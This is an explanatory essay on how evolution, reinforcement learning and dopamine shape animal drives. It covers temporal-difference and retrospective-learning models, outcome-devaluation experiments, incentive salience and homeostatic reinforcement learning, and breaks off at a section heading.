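# What evolved biological reward systems reveal about drives that arise without being specified

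## How evolution, learning and reward fit together

An animal's reward system is the set of brain circuits that respond to certain outcomes, such as a sweet taste or warmth on a cold night, and make the animal more likely to repeat whatever led to them. Over many generations, natural selection determined which outcomes these circuits respond to, without a designer or a goal. Each animal also learns to find other things rewarding during its life.

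Selection sorts organisms by fitness, which means expected reproductive success. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) defines the fitness of an animal design as the average number of offspring that animals with that design will have. So a bird killed by lightning before it breeds was as fit as its identical twin that survived.

Evolution has mostly produced animals that want food, warmth, mates and novelty, rather than descendants. Rolls (2016), in *Motivation Explained*, lists nearly fifty things that he takes to be innately rewarding or punishing. The list includes courtship, sex, attachment to infants, salt, grooming, play and sleep, but not the number of surviving descendants. Some entries are guesses (Rolls puts a question mark after the idea that flowers are pleasing because fruit will follow), but reproduction as such would still be missing if the doubtful entries were removed.

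### Two processes, one inside the other

Selection changes a population's genomes across generations, while learning changes one brain within one lifetime and depends on how past selection has shaped that brain.

A bird that eats berries can fly to either of two patches. A visit to the one by a stream yields two berries on average, and a visit to the one on a hill yields five. Selection can't build in a preference for the hill, because bushes die, new ones grow, and the bird's chicks will settle somewhere else. But sweet fruit has supplied energy wherever the bird's ancestors lived, so selection can build in a liking for sweetness, and the bird can learn where the berries are. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as two nested searches. They hypothesize that the outer search, over innate rewards, picks up regularities that hold across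 environments, while the inner search, each animal's own learning, picks up those of the place where it lives.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, has terms for describing the inner search precisely. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each state or event. In an animal, innate circuitry assigns the rewards, and we can suppose that the bird's circuitry gives one unit of reward for each berry eaten. The sweet berry is then a primary reward, meaning that it reinforces behaviour before the bird has learned anything about it. Singh and colleagues point out that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, so strictly speaking the reward is not in the berry.

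The value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. Suppose the bird begins with no expectations about the hill, so that its estimate V is 0, and after each visit moves V a fifth of the way towards the reward r that it found:

V ← V + 0.2 × (r − V)

Five berries on the first visit bring V to 1.0. Five more bring it to 1.8, a third such visit to 2.44, and after enough visits V settles close to 5. The estimate for the stream settles around 2, and the bird comes to prefer the hill. (The difference in brackets is the reward prediction error, which some dopamine neurons appear to signal.)

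Places without food acquire value too. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) defines the value of a state as the reward there plus the average value of the states that come next. A bare ridge that always leads to the hill patch is therefore worth 5. If other birds strip the bushes first on four days in ten, the ridge is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. The ridge has become a secondary reward, something that attracts the animal because it predicts a primary one.

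Engineers can give an artificial neural network a similar problem. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) studies a version in which each patch runs down as the agent feeds, and the agent has to decide when to leave. The network uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn what the agent observes into a choice. The engineer picks a score, such as berries collected. Gradient training then repeatedly estimates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would improve the score, and moves every parameter a little in the better direction. Patch foraging may be hard for common methods of this kind because the agent has to weigh what the patch yields now against what the whole landscape yields over time, and has to try leaving at many different times before it can learn which is best.

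Evolution supplied animals' reward functions, whereas engineers supply those of artificial agents. AI researchers became interested in animals because of this difference and because some of them, including Singh and colleagues, wanted artificial systems with something like an animal's curiosity. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, add that questions about what makes something an agent have become practical as artificial systems act with more autonomy.

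### Why a trait exists and how it works

There are two correct explanations for why the bird eats berries. One is that receptors in its mouth respond to sugar, and its brain, when short of energy, treats the signal as a reward. The other is that birds with this circuitry left more offspring than birds without it. Biologists call the first explanation proximate and the second ultimate. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* treats the two as complementary. An ultimate explanation concerns why a behaviour exists, and a proximate one concerns how it works. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, would abandon the word "ultimate" because some biologists use it for the history of a trait and others for its function. That seems a fair complaint, but the distinction still matters for drives, because an account of how the bird's appetite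 works need not mention offspring.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, discuss at length the error of concluding that animals pursue fitness as a goal. The error comes from confusing selection's apparent goal with the goals of the animal. Selection keeps what raises fitness, so it superficially resembles a process with fitness as its goal. Animals do have goals, in the sense that some of their psychological mechanisms steer behaviour until the world matches a state that the brain represents.

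On one view, present conditions cannot explain why an animal has the design it has, because it receives its genes at conception and selection shaped those genes in past environments. If its behaviour raises its fitness today, that is because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways its mechanisms depend on. This view is usually summarised by saying that organisms are adaptation executers, not fitness maximisers.

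The slogan is compatible with behaviour that closely matches the optimum. According to the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, an animal does best to leave a dwindling patch of food when its rate of finding food there has dropped to the average for the whole habitat, travel time included. Foraging animals leave at roughly this point. Tooby and Cosmides hold that this match must itself be explained by a mechanism in the animal. The mechanism might be as crude as a restlessness that grows when berries become scarce, provided it worked well enough in the ancestral habitat.

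Tooby and Cosmides quote a dissenting view from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that the varied social strategies within a species could all express one deep rule, such as maximising the number of offspring reared to maturity. A more philosophical objection is that executing adaptations may just be how animals maximise fitness, in the same way that a chess program tries to win by executing instructions. The slogan would then merely describe the same process at a lower level.

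But the two descriptions predict different behaviour when the environment changes. An animal that tracked fitness would drop a behaviour that no longer helped it leave offspring, while an animal that runs inherited mechanisms would carry on. Symons gives a human case, from observations that the anthropologist Robert Bailey reported in 1985. The Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, had only recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, which obviously harmed their health. Bailey knew Efe who, for a twelve-hour supply, would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day. Men who smoked tended to be poorer, and poorer men were less successful in obtaining wives.

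Those correlations alone do not show that smoking reduced the number of children anyone had. Still, a general rule of maximising offspring does not easily explain the effort and the damage, whereas drugs acting on reward circuitry that evolved in their absence would. Symons similarly argues that the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits people now.

### Three senses of "unspecified"

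A drive is an internal state that makes an agent persistently pursue a kind of outcome by varied means, and pursue it less once the agent has it or it loses its value. Usage varies, and Rolls uses the word only for the state behind a fixed response, with "motivated behaviour" for cases where the means can vary. When people say that nobody specified a drive, they can mean different things.

A selected drive is one that natural selection built in, like the bird's appetite for sugar. No designer wrote it down, but genes specify it in the sense that they direct the growth of the circuits. According to Rolls, the great advantage of this arrangement is that genes need to specify only the goal. The animal can learn the actions that reach it, including actions that would have been useless to its ancestors.

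An acquired drive forms through learning within one lifetime, and no gene specifies its object. If a bird came to seek out a bare ridge for its own sake, and kept returning by whatever route was open long after the berry bushes beyond it had died, the ridge would be the object of an acquired drive. If the bird visits the ridge only to get to the berries, reaching the ridge is an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued only because it helps to achieve another.

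Nobody could tell the two birds apart on an ordinary morning, since both fly to the ridge. They behave differently only when the berries are gone or the bird no longer wants them. Even then, a few more visits are weak evidence that a learned attraction has become a drive in its own right. As Singh and colleagues note, a secondary reward normally loses its power unless the primary reward keeps following it, and that loss takes time.

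### Telling a drive from a reflex or a habit

Persistence is the easiest sign of a drive to observe, but also the weakest. A plant keeps bending towards the light, for example, and we can explain this without saying the plant has a drive.

Reaching the same outcome by different means is stronger evidence of a goal. Rolls proposes testing whether an animal can learn an arbitrary action, or even either of two opposite actions, to get the same outcome. If a rat can learn either to raise or to lower its tail for food, then no fixed wiring connects the sight of food to a particular movement, and something between the two represents the food as a goal.

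An animal's pursuit of a reward should also depend on its internal state. Rats normally avoid very salty food, but a salty solution can attract them after a low-sodium diet. *Neural Networks With Motivation* models the salt's subjective value as μ × r, where r is the amount of salt and μ represents the rat's need. The rat avoids salt when μ is −1 and seeks it out when μ is +1.

The most demanding test is outcome devaluation, from an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the experiment. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then repeatedly let one group eat the pellets and made the rats ill with lithium chloride injections, until they ate fewer pellets. A comparison group received the pellets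 and the injections at separate times. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no pellets came out. The rats that had learned to associate the pellets with illness pressed less than the comparison group.

Because the pellets were withheld in the final test, no rat could discover during it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. The rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. If the sight of the lever had triggered the press, making the pellets unpleasant would not have affected pressing. The result also shows that the rats pressed in order to get the pellets. It does not show whether the appetite for sucrose is innate. Testing that requires looking at an animal's first encounter with a sweet taste, which is already rewarding.

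Later experiments made the test harder to interpret. Balleine and Dickinson found that after a single pairing of sucrose with illness, rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test, as though they first had to learn that they no longer liked it. Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed less even without the second taste. Balleine and colleagues argue that whether rats need the second taste depends on how close the action is to the food. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one bout of illness, the rats performed the second action less, but they performed the first less only if they had tasted the sucrose again. So an animal can look goal-directed at one step of a sequence and habit-bound at another, and it may keep performing an early step just because it has not yet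 learned what the outcome is now worth.

Practice also changes the result. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams first reported that moderately trained rats respond to devaluation while overtrained rats do not. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some mice had two days on the final training schedule and others had seven. Before each test, the mice could drink freely for 45 minutes, and were given either the flavour they had been working for or the other one. The short-trained mice pressed less after filling up on their own flavour, while the long-trained mice pressed about as much either way. When the researchers changed the rules so that every press delayed the next drink, the long-trained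 mice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. Inhibiting the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, made long-trained mice sensitive to the drink's value again.

It is less clear how reliably practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which actions stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that insufficient devaluation of an outcome can make goal-directed actions look like habits, because people who still want the outcome will keep working for it. An animal that works less after the outcome is devalued therefore shows that the outcome matters to it, but one that keeps working may either have a habit or still want the outcome.

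## What dopamine does: learning from surprise and wanting

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons release to change how other neurons respond. Most of the dopamine neurons relevant to reward are in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They send fibres to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, deep in the brain. Experiments suggest that dopamine helps an animal learn which events lead to reward, and makes the animal want a reward when it meets a cue for one. Both roles are distinct from pleasure, although newspapers often call dopamine the pleasure chemical.

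### A signal that moves from the juice to the cue

The bird in the previous section corrected its estimate of a patch only when it reached the berries. An animal can learn more if it also treats a change in its prospects as news. Reinforcement learning has a version of the reward prediction error that does this, the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the current reward, V is the value function, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the animal adds a fraction of δ to V(current state). So δ is positive both when an unexpected reward arrives and when a cue reveals that a reward is coming.

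Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and, after a pause, a drop of juice worth 1 follows. We can treat the light and the pause as two states, start both values at 0, set γ to 1 and let the animal add half of each error. On the first trial, the first error comes with the juice, when δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the pause rises to 0.5. On the second trial, δ is 0.5 when the light gives way to the pause (0 + 0.5 − 0) and 0.5 when the juice comes (1 + 0 − 0.5). The light is now worth 0.25, but the value just before it stays at 0 because the animal cannot predict when it will come on. On the third trial, the light's appearance therefore produces an error of 0.25.

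| Trial | δ when the light comes on | δ when the pause begins | δ when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice then withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Apart from rounding, the errors on every rewarded trial add up to 1, the worth of the juice. Learning just moves them earlier.

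Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this kind of calculation with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. A monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light, even though nothing in between marked the time. The burst returned when the juice came half a second early or late.

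The match is impressive, but it depends on an assumption about time. The simulated animal of Schultz and colleagues has a separate adjustable weight for every moment after the light, which lets it predict when the juice is due. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain might keep such a record, and much of the later dispute is about this assumption.

### Testing whether the signal causes learning

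Neurons could fire in this pattern without causing the animal to learn anything. To test whether the firing causes learning, researchers used an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, followed by the same food, and the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. According to prediction-error theories, the light already fully predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

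Steinberg and colleagues (2013), in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, created an artificial prediction error using optogenetics, a technique in which researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and then switch them on through an implanted optical fibre. Rats learned that a sound signalled sucrose, and were later given the sound and a visual cue together, followed by the same sucrose. In one group, the researchers made dopamine neurons fire just as the expected sucrose arrived, when δ should have been zero. When these rats later saw the visual cue alone, they spent more time at the sucrose port than rats that had been stimulated at other moments, so the artificial burst had unblocked learning about the visual cue.

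The effect of a dopamine burst on learning seems to depend on its timing. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, mice saw a stimulus and chose left or right, while brief laser pulses excited or silenced their dopamine neurons. The mice's learning depended on the error these neurons signal at the outcome, but not on the predicted value they signal before it.

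It is less obvious what the rats in such experiments learn. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) stimulated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events followed which. The rats linked the cues to whatever came next, even when that was another neutral cue, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of the equation, in which a burst of dopamine adds to a single stored number.

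### The dispute over prediction errors

Temporal-difference learning works forwards, from a cue to the reward that follows. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals instead work backwards from an important event, searching their memory for what came before it. Their model is called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations).

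The two directions can give very different numbers. Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets 10 drops of sugar water, each just after a tone. Looking back, a tone preceded every drop, so the backward probability is 1. Looking forward, only one tone in ten leads to sugar. The mouse can get from one to the other with Bayes' rule:

P(reward follows cue) = P(cue preceded reward) × P(reward) / P(cue) = 1 × 10/100 = 0.1

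In ANCCR, the animal stores the backward probability in memory and updates it only when a reward arrives. A burst of dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions, measuring dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, a part of the striatum where support for the prediction-error theory had been strongest. In one test, mice new to experiments received drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response grew in every mouse, whereas a prediction error should be largest for the first drops and then shrink slightly as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so slowly learning that sugar is good does not explain the growth.

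In another test, one tone led to a second tone, which led to sugar, and the researchers suppressed dopamine from the second tone until the sugar arrived. The temporal-difference model predicted that the mice would fail to learn, but all of them learned, and the first tone came to trigger dopamine release. In the middle column of the table above, the error moves gradually backwards through the pause. Jeong and colleagues did not see this shift, although Amo and colleagues had reported one earlier the same year.

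These results count against the standard version of temporal-difference learning, but another version might still explain them. The theory's predictions depend on how the animal divides its experience into states, and Jeong and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out every possible division.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught 30 mice that an odour, A, was followed by water with probability 0.75. They then gave some mice extra water, without warning, on trials that had previously been blank. Others got the same extra water, but preceded by a new odour, C. The usual measure of contingency, the probability of water after A minus its probability on other trials, was the same for both groups (0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25). Yet the mice that got water without warning licked less in response to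 A, while those that smelled C first licked as much as before. The dopamine response to A fell in both groups, but much less in the mice that smelled C.

Temporal-difference learning can explain this if waiting between trials counts as a state with its own value. The error at odour A is the value of A minus the value of waiting. If A is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.1 (invented numbers), the error is 0.6. Unannounced water raises the value of waiting, say to 0.4, and the error falls to 0.3. When odour C always comes before the extra water, the water is further in the future for the waiting mouse, so discounting keeps the value of waiting lower. Qian and colleagues got the best match from a model in which the mouse becomes increasingly confident that the next trial is about to start. They also tried 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none reproduced the difference between the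 groups. A commentary published alongside, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the results as reaffirming the prediction-error theory.

In January 2026, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues argued in a reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, that the mice had partly treated A and C as the same kind of thing. If so, for the group with announced water, an odour still preceded every reward, which would have protected the memory of A. In support, they pointed out that the mice in Qian's experiment had learned about C unusually fast.

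Their new experiment is harder to dismiss. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar half the time. One group then heard only A, without sugar, until they stopped licking in response. When A led to sugar again, they relearned within a few trials, which shows that the memory had survived. A second group heard A without sugar and B with sugar, mixed together. Of these mice, 40% never relearned A, and the rest took as long as they had the first time. ANCCR predicts this because, in the model, each reward that comes without A weakens the memory that A precedes rewards. Suppressing dopamine when those rewards arrived prevented the erasure.

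A rival explanation is that mice infer a hidden change of context when A is no longer rewarded, and store the new experience as a separate memory. To test this, Jeong and colleagues gave another group sessions of unrewarded A alone, followed on later days by sessions of rewarded B alone. If the rival explanation were right, the original memory should have been protected by then, but the later rewards still erased it.

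Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice needed fewer rewards to learn when the rewards were further apart. They trained mice on a tone followed by sugar water. With 60 seconds between trials, the mice needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation. With 600 seconds, they needed 8.8. A dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials respectively. Learning therefore took about the same total time with about a tenth as many pairings. In most temporal-difference models, by contrast, more pairings in an hour mean more learning, because the fraction of each error that the animal adds to its estimate is a free setting.

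Mice that had only six trials a day, but 60 seconds apart, learned as slowly per trial as the original 60-second group, so fewer rewards per day did not explain the faster learning. The rule failed when trials were an hour apart, as the mice needed 3.6 trials to learn rather than the predicted 1.3.

ANCCR produces the proportional rule without further adjustment, because it updates memories at rewards and has to weight each update by the time it covers. When Burke and colleagues built the same rule into a temporal-difference model by hand, the model then roughly matched behaviour, but it still needed more total time to learn when trials were further apart and got the final size of the dopamine response wrong.

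Each theory can now explain the other's best result only with extra assumptions. The forward theory has to assume the right states and a learning rate that depends on time, and the backward theory has to assume that mice confuse two odours. I would give the erasure experiment more weight than the argument about odours, because ANCCR predicted the erasure but explained the odour result only afterwards. However, the erasure experiment comes from a single laboratory, and changing the forward theory's states has reconciled it with conflicting results before.

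Some dopamine signals do not concern reward. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine release tracked how unexpected a movement was, given the sound. If a mouse has gone left after a sound only three times in ten, the error when it next goes left is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The error shrinks as the mouse repeats the movement, whether or not the movement is rewarded. In their simulations, this signal could not by itself teach which action earned water. But once ordinary reward errors had taught the correct action, it stabilised the link between sound and movement, which could be one way an action becomes a habit.

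Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in two parts of the rat striatum followed errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward. So "reward prediction error" describes an important part of what dopamine does, but probably not all of it.

### Wanting without liking

None of these theories of learning explains why a cue should attract an animal. Berridge and Robinson separated wanting a reward from liking it in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998). They used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the striatum of rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet when sugar solution ran into their mouths, they licked their lips and stuck out their tongues as normal rats do, and they gaped at bitter solutions. They could also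 learn to dislike a sweet taste that preceded illness.

Extra dopamine increases wanting but has little effect on liking. Peciña and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice whose neurons clear dopamine slowly. These mice ran to a sweet reward with fewer pauses and distractions than normal mice, but their facial reactions showed no greater enjoyment of the taste.

Facial reactions are an imperfect measure of pleasure, because rats still make them after surgeons disconnect the forebrain from the brainstem. But destroying dopamine didn't change the rats' reactions to sugar, which suggests that dopamine isn't what makes sugar pleasant.

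Berridge and Robinson say that dopamine gives a cue "incentive salience", which means that the cue grabs the animal's attention and draws the animal towards the cue itself or the reward it predicts. Incentive salience differs from the cue's stored value because the state of the animal's brain and body can raise or lower the salience from one moment to the next.

More recent work supports a direct effect of this kind. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) reanalysed several experiments in which mice licked in anticipation of water. Even on the last day of training, when the mice had nothing left to learn, they licked more on trials where the odour had triggered a larger dopamine response (average correlation 0.33). This might only mean that the mice smelled the odour more clearly on some trials, so Hennig and colleagues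 also looked at spontaneous dopamine peaks between trials, when there was no odour. Licking increased within a quarter of a second after these peaks. The effect disappeared in one phase of the experiment, when a second odour announced extra water, so something else must control whether a peak leads to action.

Other experiments suggest that dopamine amplifies the pull of a particular cue rather than creating a general urge to act. The neuroscientist Pan reports that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of a reward can start and maintain reward-seeking, but that stimulating them in place of a cue does not make an animal seek a reward. Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, found that inhibiting dopamine neurons in rats made a cue less likely to trigger reward-seeking, but the rats still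 went to collect the reward.

*Instant transformation of learned repulsion into motivational "wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) provides striking evidence that wanting is more than stored value. Each time a metal lever slid into a rat's cage, a tube delivered salt solution as concentrated as the Dead Sea straight into the rat's mouth. The rats hated it and learned to avoid the lever. A different lever signalled sugar, and they approached that one. The researchers then injected drugs that depleted the rats' sodium, a condition the animals had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats ran to it, sniffed it and gnawed at it, even though they had not yet tasted salt in their new condition.

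A stored value cannot explain this. The rat had learned only bad things about the lever, so suppose that training had left the lever with a value of −1. In the temporal-difference equation, that number can rise only after a positive error. For that, the rat would have to taste the salt and find it good, or reach a state it already valued, and it had done neither.

The rat must have stored a more specific memory, that this lever signals salt, and combined it with its present need. In the formula μ × r from the previous section, the memory supplies the amount of salt, r, and the sodium shortage makes μ positive. A rat that planned ahead could do the same by imagining the salt and judging how good it would be now, but it too would need to know that salt is good for an animal short of sodium. These rats had never had the chance to learn that, so the knowledge must come from innate circuitry.

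This change happened much faster than some of those in the previous section's devaluation experiments, where rats sometimes needed a second taste of sucrose first. One difference is that those rats had to decide whether to perform a learned action, whereas here the cue itself became attractive. Another is that natural selection may have prepared rats for sodium shortage, but it could not have prepared them for lithium injections after a sugar pellet.

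### Where the mechanism breaks

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would work for electrical stimulation through electrodes in their brains. Schultz and colleagues note that pathways associated with dopamine neurons are among the best sites for this stimulation, and that rats often prefer it to food and sex. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for stimulation. Some rats spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved.

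An electrode excites every fibre near its tip, so these early experiments could not show that dopamine was responsible. Optogenetics can activate dopamine neurons alone. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, mice learn to press a lever that triggers this activation, and some keep pressing even when each press may also shock their feet.

The stimulation gives the animal neither food nor a mate, but its ancestors never encountered electrodes, so selection could not favor resistance to them. Drugs exploit the same vulnerability. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's action on its target neurons. *A history of addiction through the six editions of Kandel's Principles* (Santiago-Martinez, Hertog and colleagues, 2026) traces how the leading neuroscience textbook came to connect addiction with this system. The textbook's 2012 edition defined addiction as "compulsive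 drug use despite significantly negative consequences".

David Redish turned the idea into an equation in *Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004). With a natural reward, the error disappears once the animal predicts the reward correctly, and the value stops rising. Redish supposed that a drug adds a surge of dopamine, D, that no prediction can cancel:

δ = max(r + γV(next state) − V(current state) + D, D)

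The error can then never fall below D. If D is 0.2 and the animal adds half of each error to its estimate of the drug's value, the estimate rises by at least 0.1 with every dose. After a hundred doses it has risen by at least 10 and is still climbing, whereas the estimate for a juice worth 1 would have levelled off at 1. This would explain why an addict keeps choosing the drug over things that matter more to them.

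The model makes a risky prediction about blocking, which happens because a fully predicted reward produces no prediction error. If cocaine always produces an error, a new cue that accompanies it should always gain value, and blocking should fail.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this on rats that poked their noses into a hole for injections of cocaine. For five sessions, one group heard a tone with every injection, while the other had no cue. Both groups then had five sessions in which a tone and a light accompanied each injection. In a final test, the rats without the earlier tone learned to press a lever just to turn on the light, but the rats that had heard it did not. Their earlier learning about the tone had blocked learning about the light.

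Prediction can therefore cancel cocaine's effect on learning, at least in these conditions, so Redish's model is wrong in its original form. The broader point that drugs act directly on reward circuitry still stands. The result is also compatible with Robinson and Berridge's 1993 explanation that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive, so that drug cues trigger stronger and stronger wanting. On that account, people can learn the cues in the ordinary way, but because the cues come to trigger more wanting, people can crave a drug they no longer enjoy much.

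### Where the reward comes from

Dopamine neurons respond in much the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Other circuits have to identify which reward the animal has found.

Researchers can also pair the signal with almost anything. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, experimenters picked one movement from a mouse's ordinary repertoire and stimulated its dopamine neurons whenever it made that movement, which it then made more often. When they switched the stimulation to a quite different movement, the new one became frequent and the old one fell back to its original level. Stimulating equally often but at random moments did not sustain the new movement.

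So dopamine can make an animal repeat an action that is of no use to it, and useful objects have to be selected earlier, by whatever makes dopamine neurons fire. In the temporal-difference equation, that input is the term r, which the learning rule takes as given. ANCCR has the same gap, since it starts from some stimuli that are innately meaningful and works out what causes them. Dopamine underlies learning and much of motivation, but it does not by itself determine what is rewarding. For food and salt, that depends largely on the state of the body, and hunger changes how strongly dopamine neurons respond to food.

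## How bodily needs become drives

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an outcome reinforces behaviour because it reduces a drive. In his drive-reduction theory, a need is a gap between the body's present state and its best state, and a drive is the motivation that the gap produces. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes this as the dominant theory of motivation in psychology during the 1940s and 1950s.

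Critics then pointed out that Hull's theory could not explain why food injected into a vein is not rewarding even though it meets the need for energy, why money is rewarding even though it meets no bodily need, or why animals eat, drink and shiver before they have any deficit to correct. Keramati and Gutkin tried to answer these criticisms by writing Hull's theory as an equation and combining it with reinforcement learning. The result is called homeostatic reinforcement learning, after homeostasis, the process that keeps temperature, blood sugar and other bodily variables within narrow limits.

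### Reward as a fall in drive

Each variable in the theory has a set point, the level that regulation defends. The drive, D, is a single number that measures how far the body is from all its set points at once, so the word has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. For an animal with only two variables, energy E and water W, with set points E* and W*:

D = (|E* − E|ⁿ + |W* − W|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The exponents n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as the body gets further from its set points.

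Suppose that both set points are 10, n is 4, m is 2, and a meal adds 2 units of energy. An animal with 6 units of energy and 10 units of water has a drive of √(4⁴) = 16. After the meal it is 2 units short of energy, and its drive is √(2⁴) = 4. The meal's reward is therefore 16 − 4 = 12.

| Energy before the meal | Water | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
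| 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 6 | 6 | 22.6 | 16.5 | 6.1 |

The meal is worth three times as much to an animal that is 4 units short as to one that is 2 units short, and it is a punishment to an animal already at its set point. In the last row, thirst roughly halves the value of food to a hungry animal. Real needs compete similarly. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a calcium shortage reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

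Some of this depends on the choice of exponents. If n and m were both 2, D would be ordinary straight-line distance, and the meal would be worth 2 to both hungry animals in the first two rows, provided they had enough water. Keramati and Gutkin need n > m > 1 to make food more valuable to a hungrier animal. That effect is well established in rats, which press a lever more times for food after longer deprivation, but the exponents have to be chosen to fit it, so the theory doesn't predict it.

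Keramati and Gutkin's formula makes a riskier prediction about large rewards. The value of a meal rises with its size, peaks when the meal exactly fills the gap, and then falls, eventually below zero. In the formula μ × r from the first section, which is roughly a straight-line approximation of this one, twice as much food is always worth twice as much.

### Why the animal has to discount

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it discounts the future. For any course of action that ends at the set points:

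total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive along the way

Because the starting drive is fixed, an animal with a discount factor γ below 1 can increase its total discounted reward only by reducing the drive it experiences along the way. Maximising reward and minimising drive therefore lead to the same behaviour. If γ is exactly 1, the drive along the way no longer affects the total, and every route to the set points earns the same reward.

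Suppose two animals start with a drive of 16. One eats a small meal at each of two steps, and its drive goes from 16 to 4 to 0. The other wanders off, gets hungrier, and finds a feast, so its drive goes from 16 to 25 to 0. Without discounting, both earn a total reward of 16. With γ = 0.9, the first earns 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6 and the second earns −9 + 0.9 × 25 = 13.5. An animal that did not discount would have no reason to avoid coming close to starvation, as long as it recovered later.

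Keramati and Gutkin present this as a reason why animals discount rewards. The proof is sound, but it depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An animal punished at every moment in proportion to its current drive would also stay near its set points, without needing to discount. So the result shows that an animal must discount if its rewards are changes in drive, but it does not explain why animals discount.

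### Acting before the need

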